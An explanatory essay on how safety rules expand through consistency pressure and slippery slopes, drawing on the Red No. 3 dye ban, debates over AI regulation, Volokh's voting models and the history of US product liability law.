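# Consistency pressure and the expansion of AI safety rules

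## What consistency pressure is

Consistency pressure is the push to extend a safety rule because leaving a similar or riskier case uncovered looks arbitrary. For example, in 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned FD&C Red No. 3, a cherry-red colouring, from lipstick and other cosmetics because rats in feeding studies had developed thyroid tumours. For more than three decades afterwards, American companies could still put the dye in candy, which people swallow, but not in lipstick.

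The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, used that mismatch in 2022, when it and 23 other organisations and scientists petitioned the FDA to ban the dye from food as well. CSPI consultant Lisa Lefferts said in *FDA says it causes cancer. Yet it's in hundreds of candies* that few parents would believe the FDA allows a known carcinogen in candy, and even fewer would believe it does so while banning the same carcinogen from makeup.

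In this story the lipstick ban is the first rule: the safety rule already in force, from which the argument for extension starts. Candy is the riskier neighbour: a similar case outside the first rule that, according to the people who want the extension, carries at least as much risk. (The "according to" matters. Whether the neighbour really is riskier is often the very thing in dispute, and the pressure can build up long before anyone has settled it.)

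Consistency pressure is seldom the only reason a rule is extended. CSPI's petition also argued that a statute, the Delaney Clause, forbids the FDA to approve any colour additive that causes cancer in animals. That argument would have been just as strong if the FDA had never regulated cosmetics. The lipstick comparison made the gap in the rules embarrassing. Scandal, lobbying or the plain wording of a statute can each produce an extension that looks like the result of consistency pressure. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask which demands would remain if the first rule had never existed.

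### The a fortiori argument and its hidden premise

Behind the pressure there is usually an argument, and it has an old name. An a fortiori argument (Latin for "from the stronger") holds that if a rule makes sense for a lesser case, it makes all the more sense for a greater one. Peter Lurie, CSPI's president, got one into a single sentence: if the data were strong enough to ban the dye from cosmetics 30 years earlier, they were "surely strong enough to ban it today in foods". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

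1. The first rule is worth having, because of the risk it guards against.
2. The neighbour carries at least as much of that risk.
3. Therefore the same rule is worth having for the neighbour.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The second premise compares two risks, but the conclusion recommends a rule, and a rule is only worth having if it reduces the risk without too many drawbacks. The argument also needs the premise that the rule would work as well in the new case as it does in the old one, which people tend to leave unstated.

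Let r be the harm a case would cause without the rule, e the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and c the total downside of the rule, including the useful things people lose because of it. The rule is worth having when e × r is greater than c. The first premise means that this holds for the original case, and the second means that r is at least as large for the neighbour. Neither premise limits the neighbour's e or c, so together they don't establish that the rule is worth having there.

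In an invented example, the original case would cause 100 units of harm without a rule. The rule prevents 60 of them and imposes a burden of 20, for a net benefit of 40. The neighbouring case would cause 300 units of harm, but the rule fits it badly. It prevents only 5% of the harm, or 15 units, and imposes a burden of 50, for a net loss of 35. Both stated premises are true in this example, but the conclusion is false. For the conclusion to follow, the rule must also be at least as effective in the new case and no more burdensome there (or, more loosely, its burden must not grow faster than the harm it prevents).

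The hidden premise holds up fairly well for Red No. 3. The FDA keeps a list of permitted colours and uses, and companies may not use a colour in a way that isn't listed. This restriction works the same way for candy as for lipstick. On cost, CSPI's Lurie argued that food dyes mostly exist to make junk food look attractive, and asked, "When the purpose is purely cosmetic, why is any level of risk acceptable?" Taken literally, that goes too far, because reformulating a product costs money and a small enough risk might not be worth removing. But it is the right sort of argument, because it addresses the cost, c, and not only the risk, r.

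The first premise turned out to be the weaker part of Lurie's argument. The FDA (2025) now holds that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. In its Federal Register (2025) order, the agency found that the dye in food still met the ordinary safety standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", but banned it anyway because the Delaney Clause left no discretion. An a fortiori argument can only extend whatever justification the first rule already had. If the FDA is right about the science, the inference from lipstick to candy was fine, but the rat tumours were never much of a reason to worry about lipstick.

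### Four ways to answer an inconsistency

When someone points out that two similar cases are treated differently, the obvious response is to extend the rule. CSPI wanted this for Red 3 and got it. In January 2025 the FDA revoked the dye's food listing and gave food makers until January 2027 to reformulate. In CSPI's *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*, Lurie welcomed the end of a "regulatory paradox".

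The paradox could also have been resolved by levelling down, which means restoring consistency by relaxing or repealing the first rule instead of extending it. Allowing the dye in lipstick again would have made the two cases match just as well. CSPI had no reason to ask for that, because it thinks the dye is dangerous. But a person who knows only that the FDA treats lipstick and candy differently has no grounds for preferring one remedy to the other. Choosing between them requires evidence about what the dye does to people and what the rule does about it. This is easy to miss because people who complain about an inconsistency usually have a remedy in mind already.

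Another response is to justify the difference, which is not the same as explaining it. The treatment of Red No. 3 had a good explanation, set out in the Federal Register: the cosmetics listing was provisional and ended when the FDA declined to renew it, while the food listing had been permanent since 1969 and needed a formal repeal. But that gives nobody a reason to think the dye is safer in food. A justification would have to refute the second premise or the hidden one, by showing that the neighbour carries less risk or that the rule would work worse or cost more there.

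Finally, regulators can tolerate the inconsistency. Their time is limited, and fixing a mismatch can be more trouble than leaving it. The FDA left this one in place for 35 years, although it had said in 1990 that it would "take steps" to ban the food uses too. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a regulator chose to tolerate an inconsistency or simply neglected it.

Of these four responses, only extension can go too far, so it needs two further terms. An extension is principled if the first rule's justification holds for the new case and the rule would work there with acceptable drawbacks. Scope creep is the growth of a rule past the cases that its justification supports. Both can begin with the same complaint about unequal treatment.

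In comments on AI regulation, the International Center for Law & Economics warns that a rule can be broad enough to prohibit beneficial uses yet too narrow to catch the actual harms, a problem economists call targeting errors. A rule copied from one product to another seems especially prone to this, since its scope was set for the first product.

### The sandwich comparison

Campaigners for AI regulation also make an a fortiori argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a festival audience in September 2023 that "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has since adopted the line. His institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is scientific consensus that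 it can be done safely and strong public support.

Tegmark told the full story in July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. The health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He replies that he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots he doesn't know how to control. The inspector has to admit that all of this is legal.

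In this example, the first rule is the kitchen inspection and the riskier related activity is advanced AI. The comparison of risks is strong, since the worst possible bioweapon would be far more harmful than the worst possible sandwich. The description of the law is weaker, because neither Russell nor Tegmark counts the rules on each side and the inspector's reply relies too heavily on the word "legal".

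The standard response is that existing law already covers much of what people do with AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress in September 2025 that every state already has generally applicable laws that can address real-world harms from AI. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) reviewed those laws field by field in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, and their findings support Thierer to a fair extent for ordinary commercial uses. The Fair Housing Act applies to a landlord who screens tenants with an algorithm, and federal employment law applies to an employer who uses software to screen applicants. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the federal consumer finance regulator said in 2023 that there is "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

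But Brennen and colleagues also found gaps. For instance, no federal or state law requires insurers to test whether their AI models make accurate decisions. More importantly, general consumer statutes mostly apply after somebody has been harmed, and they don't require a company to audit its system beforehand. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, a Future of Life Institute paper (Tsalidis, 2026), reports that AI developers dispute even after-the-fact protection, arguing that state product liability laws do not apply to them.

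The sandwich line is wrong if it means that no laws apply to AI, but it is much stronger if it means that an inspector can stop a sandwich before anyone eats it and nobody has the same power over an AI model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate with former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, Tegmark fell back on this narrower claim. Ball objected that there were "tons of binding regulations" on frontier AI in America, and Tegmark answered that none of them prevented a launch. Ball conceded that suing afterwards is a poor remedy for the largest risks. If a developer's recklessness caused a pandemic with $100 trillion in damages, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company without fully compensating the victims.

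Ball's other replies in The Cognitive Revolution's debate cover nearly all the alternatives to extension. He said America over-regulates sandwiches, which is an argument for levelling down, though he didn't press it very hard. He also said safety standards for AI would develop gradually, over a decade or more, as people gained experience with it, which amounts to living with the gap for now. Tegmark thinks this approach would be fine for cars but fatal for superintelligence, where even one mistake may be too many.

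Ball also tried to justify the difference by changing the comparison. He pointed out that the sandwich shop probably relies on computers to get its ham delivered, yet no one regulates those computers as food equipment. Society treats them as general-purpose technology and regulates particular uses. If AI is most like computers, rather than restaurants or medicines, consistency is a reason for fewer rules on the model itself. Neither man can win this exchange by appealing to consistency, because they disagree about which things AI is similar to.

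Medicine and aviation are closer comparisons to AI than sandwiches are. In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, Rao (2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI argued for approaching it like these and other critical technologies. In both industries, a mistake can kill many people. But the comparison still relies on the hidden premise that regulators know what to check, as a health inspector knows to check for rats. Ball noted that aviation regulators do not ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash; they check specific statements about the parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard. He doubted that anyone could yet write such statements for a system as general as a frontier AI model.

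Tegmark would leave the writing to the companies, as drug regulation does, and require them to demonstrate safety to independent experts. At first, he would settle for a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would happily support a pass-or-fail test for such worries if someone could devise one, and that the labs would probably run it even if no law required it.

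## How one rule makes the next more likely

Legislators who adopt a narrow safety rule may sincerely want it to stay narrow, but that depends on later voters, legislators and judges, who may not support the limits they inherit. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, tried to explain how this widening happens. He counts something as a slippery slope whenever a decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. This can be true even if B doesn't follow logically from A and there is a good line between them, as long as other people are unlikely to hold that line.

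His equality slippery slope expresses consistency pressure in numbers. A half-measure leads to a wider one because some people dislike unequal treatment more than they dislike either extreme.

### Six groups of voters

Volokh's own example is about school vouchers, which a state might offer for no private schools, for secular ones only, or for religious ones too. (He would choose the widest option himself, as he says in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Equality Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.) The same sums work for a safety rule. Suppose the batteries in e-bikes and e-scooters sometimes catch fire, and a legislature has three options:

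- **0:** nobody has to test batteries.
- **A:** e-bike makers have to test them before sale.
- **B:** e-bike makers and e-scooter makers both have to.

The voters fall into six groups, with Volokh's rankings and shares:

| Group | Ranking, best to worst | Attitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, A, B | As little testing as possible | 10% |
| 2 | 0, B, A | No testing is best, but if e-bike makers must test, scooter makers should too | 20% |
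| 3 | A, 0, B | Test e-bikes, but definitely leave scooters alone | 20% |
| 4 | A, B, 0 | E-bikes only is best, but testing both beats testing neither | 10% |
| 5 | B, 0, A | Testing both is best, but singling out e-bikes is worse than doing nothing | 10% |
| 6 | B, A, 0 | As much testing as possible | 30% |

Volokh assumes that any change in the law needs 55% support, because legislatures have brakes, such as a second chamber or an executive who has to sign. The votes then go like this:

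- **From 0 straight to B:** groups 4, 5 and 6 vote yes. 10 + 10 + 30 = 50%, so it fails.
- **From 0 to A:** groups 3, 4 and 6 vote yes. 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, so it passes.
- **From A to B:** groups 2, 5 and 6 vote yes. 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, so it passes.

The legislature would have rejected the wide rule if someone had proposed it at the start, but it adopts the rule in two steps without anyone changing their mind. The second step passes because of Group 2, whose voters opposed testing e-bikes but think it unfair to exempt scooter makers once e-bike makers have to test.

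Group 3 has the most to regret, because its members wanted only the e-bike rule, provided the votes to pass it, and ended up with the outcome they like least. They can't easily undo it, because only groups 1, 2 and 3 prefer no testing to testing both. Together those groups have 50% of the votes, again short of the 55% they need.

Group 2 would have liked repealing the e-bike rule (levelling down) even more than extending it. But only groups 1, 2 and 5, which add up to 40%, prefer no rule to the narrow one. So the people who mind the inconsistency support extension because it is the remedy they can get.

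This happens because groups 2 and 5 have what Volokh calls multi-peaked preferences, meaning they like both ends better than the middle. With single-peaked preferences, a person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. If everybody is like that, a narrow rule is fairly unlikely to lead to a wide one. Say 30% want no rule, 40% want the narrow one and 30% want the wide one. The moderates can join the enthusiasts to pass the narrow rule and then join the opponents to stop the wide one. Although Volokh is defending slippery slope arguments, he concedes that this picture is often a sensible first approximation.

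So the slope depends on how many voters object to unequal treatment. Suppose that 15 of group 2's 20 points stop objecting and move to group 1, which now has 25% while group 2 has 5%. The first two votes still come out at 50% and 60%, because both groups voted no in each. But the move from A to B now gets only 5 + 10 + 30 = 45%, so the law stops at e-bikes, even though scooters are as similar to e-bikes and as likely to catch fire as they were before. If the other groups' yes votes stay fixed, group 2 needs at least 15% for the second step to pass.

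The number of objectors doesn't always have to be large. Volokh gives another split in which 42% are in group 1, 2% each in groups 2 and 3, and 54% in group 6. The wide rule gets 54% on its own and falls one point short, but each of the two smaller steps gets 56%. Here 2% of voters tip the result, though only because the wide rule was already so close to winning. Both splits are invented, and Volokh calls his models stylized. To apply them to a real rule, someone would have to find out how many people think like group 2, perhaps with a survey.

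### When judges do the extending

Judges may be more prone to this than legislators. They have to give reasons for their decisions, they reason by analogy with earlier cases, and they see treating like cases alike as part of their job.

Some of the widening comes from the reasons given for a rule. Volokh imagines the US Supreme Court letting the government ban racial, sexual and religious slurs because epithets add little to rational political discourse. Some people would say the same of profanity or flag burning, so a lower court might feel bound to let the government ban those too. The justices may never have wanted that, but lower courts have to apply the Court's written justification, however far it reaches.

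A careful court can write a narrower justification, for example that only bigoted slurs have so little value. This frees lower courts from having to go further, but it doesn't stop later judges from going further because they find the distinction unconvincing. Suppose the nine justices divide like this:

- Four want to let the government ban all epithets, and would settle for a ban on bigoted ones.
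- Three want to protect all epithets, but think that singling out the bigoted ones is the worst option of all.
- Two want a ban on bigoted epithets only, and would rather protect everything than ban everything.

A proposal to adopt the wide ban directly loses 5–4. The narrow ban wins 6–3, and a proposal to widen it then wins 7–2. The two justices who wanted the narrow ban end up with their least favourite result. Five of the nine would still rather protect all epithets than none, but if even one of them feels obliged to respect precedent, the wide ban stays.

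The two justices could write that their decision goes no further, but that statement wouldn't bind anybody. Lawyers call it dictum, a remark that later judges may consider but don't have to follow because it isn't needed to decide the case. It is also unlikely to persuade judges who prefer the wide rule on grounds of equality. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains that these judges know where the justices wanted to stop and think they were wrong to stop there. Likewise, legislators can write into a rule a promise not to extend it, but the next legislature can delete that promise.

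Volokh thinks this sort of slippage seems to have happened with assisted suicide in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients die. They then extended this leniency to cases where patients were suffering unbearably but weren't dying, and in 1994 to the case of a fifty-year-old woman whose suffering was mental, partly because her two sons had died. The court held that what mattered was whether the suffering was irreversible, "not the source of it". It still found the doctor guilty because he had skipped some procedural safeguards, but it withheld punishment. Whether these rulings were principled extensions or scope creep depends on whether the real justification all along was unbearable suffering or the fact that the first patients were dying anyway, and the order of the rulings can't settle that.

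Sometimes judges go further and make equal treatment compulsory. If a legislature bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes, American courts will probably strike the law down for favouring some messages over others. But the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on all such picketing. So legislators who want a ban with the exemption probably can't have it, even if they all think labour disputes are different.

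### Slopes that have nothing to do with equality

A first rule can also make the next one cheaper. Volokh's example is cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of the public want no cameras, 20% want plain ones, and 60% want cameras with face recognition, but 30% of each group that wants cameras think the equipment costs too much. A proposal to start with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote. Plain cameras pass with 56%, because everyone willing to pay for face recognition also votes for them. Once the city has bought the cameras, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60%.

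From the outside this looks like the battery example, but none of the voters had to care about fairness. Age checks may work similarly, because a website that has installed them for one law can comply with the next law more cheaply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* suggests asking what information, tools, experience or legal power a proposal would leave the government with, and what else that would make easier.

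A rule can change people's attitudes too. A person who knows nothing about peyote might reasonably assume that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, and conclude that it is dangerous. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, people on both sides argued about whether the internet was like the telephone, and hardly anyone asked whether the telephone ruling had been right.

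A wide rule can also come to look moderate when someone proposes a wider one. In an experiment by the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, half the subjects preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When an expensive third camera was added, subjects chose the mid-priced one more than two and a half times as often as the cheap one. Similarly, a total ban on handguns looks extreme next to a ban on cheap handguns, but less so once cheap handguns are banned and somebody has proposed banning rifles as well.

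This isn't necessarily bad, because people may have learned something from watching the narrow rule work. Volokh points out that some people call this learning and others call it desensitisation, and which word is right depends on whether the new attitude is better informed than the old one.

Finally, a series of small steps may get through because nobody bothers to oppose them. Most people have never owned a .50-calibre rifle and won't read about a proposal to ban it. Journalists prefer new stories to updates on old ones. A committed minority can therefore win a series of small extensions where a single large proposal would have provoked opposition. This is nearly the reverse of consistency pressure, which depends on someone noticing a mismatch and complaining about it.

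In practice, the mechanisms operate at the same time. When people find a way around a narrow rule, its supporters propose a small amendment to close the loophole. Some voters back it because they hate to see people get away with evasion, others because they have grown used to the rule, and the rest let it pass because it's small. An observer can't tell from a single vote how much each reason contributed.

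### Most first steps lead nowhere

Many narrow rules have stayed narrow, which suggests that slippery slopes are less common than the people who warn about them imply. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the classic case for caution about slippery slope arguments in a 1985 article, *Slippery Slopes*. He called the decision being considered the "instant case" and the feared later decision the "danger case". Someone who makes a slippery slope argument concedes that the instant case is acceptable in itself, but predicts that accepting it will make the danger case more likely. Because this is a prediction about what people will do, it needs evidence about how people behave.

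Schauer also distinguished slippery slopes from a problem he called excess breadth. *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, by Mayo, illustrates this problem with Schauer's example of a government that bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because it could endanger the public. That reason already covers much other writing, such as articles about the dangers of seat belts. The bad result, a ban on that writing too, doesn't require a slippery slope, because the government has already accepted a reason that justifies it.

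This distinction is useful for safety rules. If the stated reason for the first rule also covers the neighbouring case, people who extend the rule are only applying what the government already said, and anyone who objects should object to the reason. Mayo doubts that the line is so clear outside the courts, since people often act without settling on a reason. A grandparent who buys one grandchild an unusually expensive present may or may not have set a precedent for the others. Similarly, it is harder to tell whether a company has set a precedent when it quietly changes its product rules than when an agency publishes its reasoning, as a court does.

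Income tax is the best example of the basic objection, though. The Dish's *Slippery Slopes That Don’t Exist* (2011) quotes the law professor Andrew Koppelman, who observes that the US government's power to tax incomes would in theory let it take 100% of them. It doesn't, because it has no incentive to wreck the economy. In Volokh's terms, there is no group 2 here, because nobody thinks a 30% tax is such an unfair compromise that 100% would be better. Schauer himself wrote that many slippery slope claims are "widely exaggerated", in a passage The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes with approval.

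Another objection is that if the danger case really is bad, people can refuse it when it comes up. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), call this the automaton objection, because the person giving the warning seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that can't help doing the wrong thing. Volokh replies that the people who decide later may not be the people who are worried now. Group 3, for example, would want to stop at e-bikes but won't have the votes to do it.

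*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes 15 regulatory objectives, mostly about process, such as documentation and risk assessment, and considers the complaint that they would lead to heavier regulation. It answers that any later rules would depend on human decision-makers acting on evidence, and that the earlier rules would not make them inevitable. That's true, but a slippery slope can be worth worrying about without being inevitable, and every slope in Volokh's article also depends on human decision-makers. Mandatory documentation would make later rules easier to write and enforce, much as a gun register makes confiscation easier. The stronger part of the answer is that the information might also show that heavier rules are unnecessary, so developers who expect that result have less to fear from collecting it.

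Rizzo and Whitman note that if enough people believe a slippery slope warning, they may refuse the first step, and then the slide never happens. So we may observe fewer slides than would have occurred without warnings. But a believer can use this argument to excuse any failed prediction, so it is a reason to be careful with the statistics, not evidence that a particular slope is slippery.

### When fear of the next step blocks the first

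If group 3 in the battery example foresees that a rule for e-bikes will lead to a rule for scooters, its members will vote against the e-bike rule even though they want it. Support for the rule then falls from 60% to 40% and the law doesn't change, although 60% of voters think that testing e-bikes is better than testing nothing. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. He thinks gun registration may be an example, since some gun owners might accept a register if they could be sure that no one would later use it to confiscate their guns.

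Apple dropped a child-safety measure partly for this kind of reason. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Apple's staff would review an account only after roughly 30 matches. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that governments would soon want phones to look for other things, such as political material. Apple promised to refuse such requests, but it paused the plan a month later and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it.

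Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained Apple's refusal in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted the company to detect child sexual abuse images. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also wrote that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance and could create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems.

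This fear is mostly that adding another list of forbidden images would take little effort once the software is on the phones. But consistency pressure also plays some part. A company that scans for nothing can give every government the same answer, while one that already scans for one kind of illegal image has to explain why it won't scan for another kind that some government considers just as harmful. Apple's promise to refuse may have been sincere, but it couldn't bind Apple's future managers or any country's lawmakers, just as a judge's remark that a ruling goes no further can't bind later judges.

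The Heat Initiative thought a good first step was lost, and the system would have uncovered abuse if it had worked as Apple designed it. But Neuenschwander's point about thieves would count against the plan even if no government had ever asked for more. So fear of the next step was only one of Apple's reasons, and it's hard to say whether it was decisive.

People who want A without B can reassure group 3 in ways that are harder to undo than a promise, though none is a guarantee. Volokh suggests a constitutional right that rules B out, which can make modest regulation easier to pass because its opponents have less to fear. A city that wants street cameras without face recognition can buy cameras that are incompatible with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* proposes trades in which each side gets something, such as adding a new gun control while relaxing an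 old one. These trades address a slightly different worry, that a win will make one side look strong and help it win again.

### How to tell that consistency did it

In 1993 Sandra Starr, vice chairwoman of the Princeton Regional Health Commission in New Jersey, denied that the town was sliding towards a complete public smoking ban. She said the commission only wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh puts the two news reports next to each other at the end of his article, but they don't show that one policy caused the other. Opinion about smoking may have shifted enough in seven years for Princeton to pass the ban anyway. Volokh admits that this is a general problem, and that he left out detailed case studies because it is so hard to know whether the later policy would have happened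 without the earlier one.

What the decision-makers said is some evidence, but campaigners will mention an inconsistency whenever it helps them, so their speeches don't prove much. The evidence is much stronger when somebody who opposed or doubted the first rule supports the extension because of it, as people in group 2 do. Justice Clarence Thomas did something very close to this in 2000, when the Supreme Court considered police checkpoints that searched for drugs. He wasn't convinced that the Court had been right to allow checkpoints for drunk drivers and near the border, but he wrote that as long as those rulings stood, they "compel upholding" drug checkpoints too. He was in dissent, so the extension failed. The reason for a vote matters as well as the vote itself, since a person who opposed street cameras as a waste of money might switch sides simply because the city has already paid for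 them.

Timing also helps show whether one rule led to another. If legislators extend a rule soon after passing it, with no new scandal, tool or change of government in between, the first rule is a likely cause of the extension, though the same public anger may have produced both. Long delays are harder to explain by consistency alone. The mismatch between lipstick and candy lasted from 1990 to 2025, so it can't fully explain why the FDA acted in 2025 and not in 2005. Something else must have changed, even if it was only that somebody filed a petition.

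The best evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without the first rule. Volokh notes that confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. It would help to know how many places registered guns and never confiscated any, and how many confiscated guns without a register. If places without the first rule adopt the wider rule at about the same time as everyone else, the likely cause is something they all share, such as a scandal or a lobbying campaign. If places with the first rule mostly leave the neighbouring case unregulated, then the consistency pressure is weak or something is counteracting it.

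Even this comparison can go wrong, because a rule in one place can create consistency pressure in others. In 1995 Wisconsin legislators were considering whether to broaden a school choice programme that had covered only Milwaukee. State senator Dale Schultz warned his colleagues that low-income voters in their own districts would ask why the state treated them differently from people in Milwaukee, and that the next vote would be on taking the programme statewide. The rest of Wisconsin would not have been an unaffected comparison for Milwaukee, because the programme was already creating pressure there.

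## Product liability, from mislabelled poison to cars and chatbots

For most of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them. By 1916 a New York driver could sue a carmaker he had never dealt with. Judges made this change mostly by comparing each new accident with earlier ones and recording which they thought it resembled. Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used their decisions as a leading example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949).

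The old rule is usually traced to an English case of 1842, Winterbottom v. Wright. A mail coach broke down and injured its driver, who sued the man responsible for maintaining it. The judges rejected the claim because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General, not the driver. One of them, Baron Alderson, made a slippery slope argument. If the courts went one step beyond the people who had signed the contract, he said, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty".

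### Poison, a flywheel and a boiler

New York's highest court took that step ten years later, in Thomas v. Winchester. Winchester's business sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as extract of dandelion, a mild medicine. The jar passed through two other druggists before some of the contents reached Mary Ann Thomas, who became dangerously ill. She had bought nothing from Winchester, but the court held him liable. It reasoned that a mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger, and that the person in danger was the patient, not the druggists who traded the jar.

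The court also contrasted the case with one involving a carelessly built wagon. If the builder sells the wagon and the buyer hires it out to somebody who is then hurt, the court said, the builder owes that person nothing.

In Loop v. Litchfield (1870), a cast-iron flywheel on a circular saw burst and killed a man who had leased the saw from its owner. The makers had plugged a hole in the rim with lead. The court thought this was different from poison, gunpowder or a loaded gun, which are harmful by nature. A flywheel was more like a wagon axle or "the common chair in which we sit", which might also break and hurt someone. (It probably didn't help the claim that the original buyer had known about the hole and accepted the risk.)

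Three years later, in Losee v. Clute, a steam boiler at a paper mill exploded and wrecked the buildings next door. The neighbour sued the boiler's makers and lost. The court relied on the flywheel case, and on the fact that the paper company had tested the boiler and taken control of it.

At this stage, judges were asking what sort of thing had caused the harm, and they counted only things that are dangerous when they work properly, such as poisons and weapons. An exploding boiler seems at least as dangerous as a jar of belladonna, so the a fortiori argument would have won easily if the judges had only been comparing risks.

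### A scaffold and a coffee urn

In Devlin v. Smith (1882), the court kept the earlier terms but applied a different test. A contractor had built a ninety-foot scaffold so that a painter's men could work on the dome of a courthouse. Part of the scaffold gave way, and one of the men fell to his death. He had no contract with the builder, but the court held that the builder could be liable.

A scaffold is more like the chair than the poison, since it is made to hold people up. But the court found that carelessness had similar consequences in both cases. If someone builds a ninety-foot scaffold badly, a worker will very probably die, just as a patient will very probably suffer if someone labels belladonna as dandelion. A thing could now count as dangerous because of a defect combined with the way people were going to use it, even if it wasn't dangerous in itself.

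Statler v. Ray (1909) applied this to a large coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. The court called the urn inherently dangerous, by which it meant that an urn full of steam and boiling water could badly hurt people if it was carelessly built. The flywheel and the boiler would have fitted that description too. Courts kept using the terms "inherently dangerous" and "imminently dangerous", but by then the terms meant nearly the opposite of what they had meant in 1870.

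### The car

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The spokes of one wheel were made of bad wood. They crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and that Buick hadn't made one.

The precedents conflicted. In 1915, a federal appeals court covering New York considered a very similar accident involving a Cadillac. It classed bottles of water under gas pressure as inherently dangerous, but grouped cars with tables, chairs and carriages, so Cadillac won. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's own court reached the opposite result.

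Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion replaced the list with a test. A product counts as a thing of danger if it is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when made negligently. If the manufacturer also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the manufacturer must make it carefully, whatever the contracts say. Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly wouldn't drive the car, so a duty owed only to the dealer wouldn't protect the people who needed it.

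That left very little outside the exception, because a product that can't hurt anyone when badly made rarely leads to an injury lawsuit. Levi concluded that the exception had replaced the rule. He saw this as part of a pattern in which judges first search for a concept while comparing cases, then sort new cases into or out of it for a time, and finally stretch it so far that it stops being useful.

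Cardozo gave fairly direct evidence that consistency pressure contributed to this expansion. He allowed that the scaffold and urn cases might have gone further than the poison case, and wrote, "If so, this court is committed to the extension." This is the pattern Volokh described, in which judges feel bound by a step that they or their predecessors took. But Cardozo also argued that rules from the age of the stagecoach didn't suit modern travel, which doesn't depend on precedent.

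Britain also had factories and cars, but not New York's series of cases. The House of Lords still adopted a general duty in 1932, after a woman said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. So the New York precedents may have brought the change forward by some years without being necessary for it. But Lord Atkin cited MacPherson with approval, so the comparison is imperfect.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett also argued from consistency in his dissent. MacPherson's car had been going only eight miles an hour, and at that speed a bad wheel on a horse-drawn carriage would have been just as dangerous. Under the existing cases, the carriage maker wouldn't have been liable. Bartlett was right that the cases were inconsistent. He would have resolved this by holding neither maker liable, whereas Cardozo's test made both liable.

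By the definition of a principled extension, Cardozo had the stronger argument. The court protected Mary Ann Thomas because a seller's carelessness would foreseeably injure someone who could not detect it, and this was just as true of MacPherson. The rule would also work for cars, because Buick could inspect wheels at a reasonable cost.

The courts did not take all of Alderson's fifty steps, however. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an accounting firm had audited carelessly. Cardozo refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for negligence, because careless words can reach an unlimited number of people and cost them an unlimited amount. He was willing to extend manufacturers' duty of care but was much more cautious about liability for careless statements, a difference that chatbots have made important again.

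### What an analogy needs

The federal judges in the Cadillac case and the New York judges in MacPherson read the same precedents, and they reached opposite answers about which things a car resembles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out what has to happen between the resemblance and the result in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), and the account in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) has five steps. Filled in with the urn and the car, they are:

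1. The urn had certain features. It was dangerous if badly made, the public would be near it, and it held steam under pressure.
2. The Buick had the first two features but not the third.
3. The law made the urn's manufacturer liable.
4. Some principle explains why.
5. The principle also covers the Buick, so Buick is liable too.

The fourth step is the crucial one and the hardest. If the principle is that manufacturers must protect people whom their carelessness will foreseeably endanger, the car is covered. If it is that manufacturers must be careful with things under pressure, the car isn't. Both principles explain the urn. (The second can't explain the scaffold, which is a good reason to prefer the first.)

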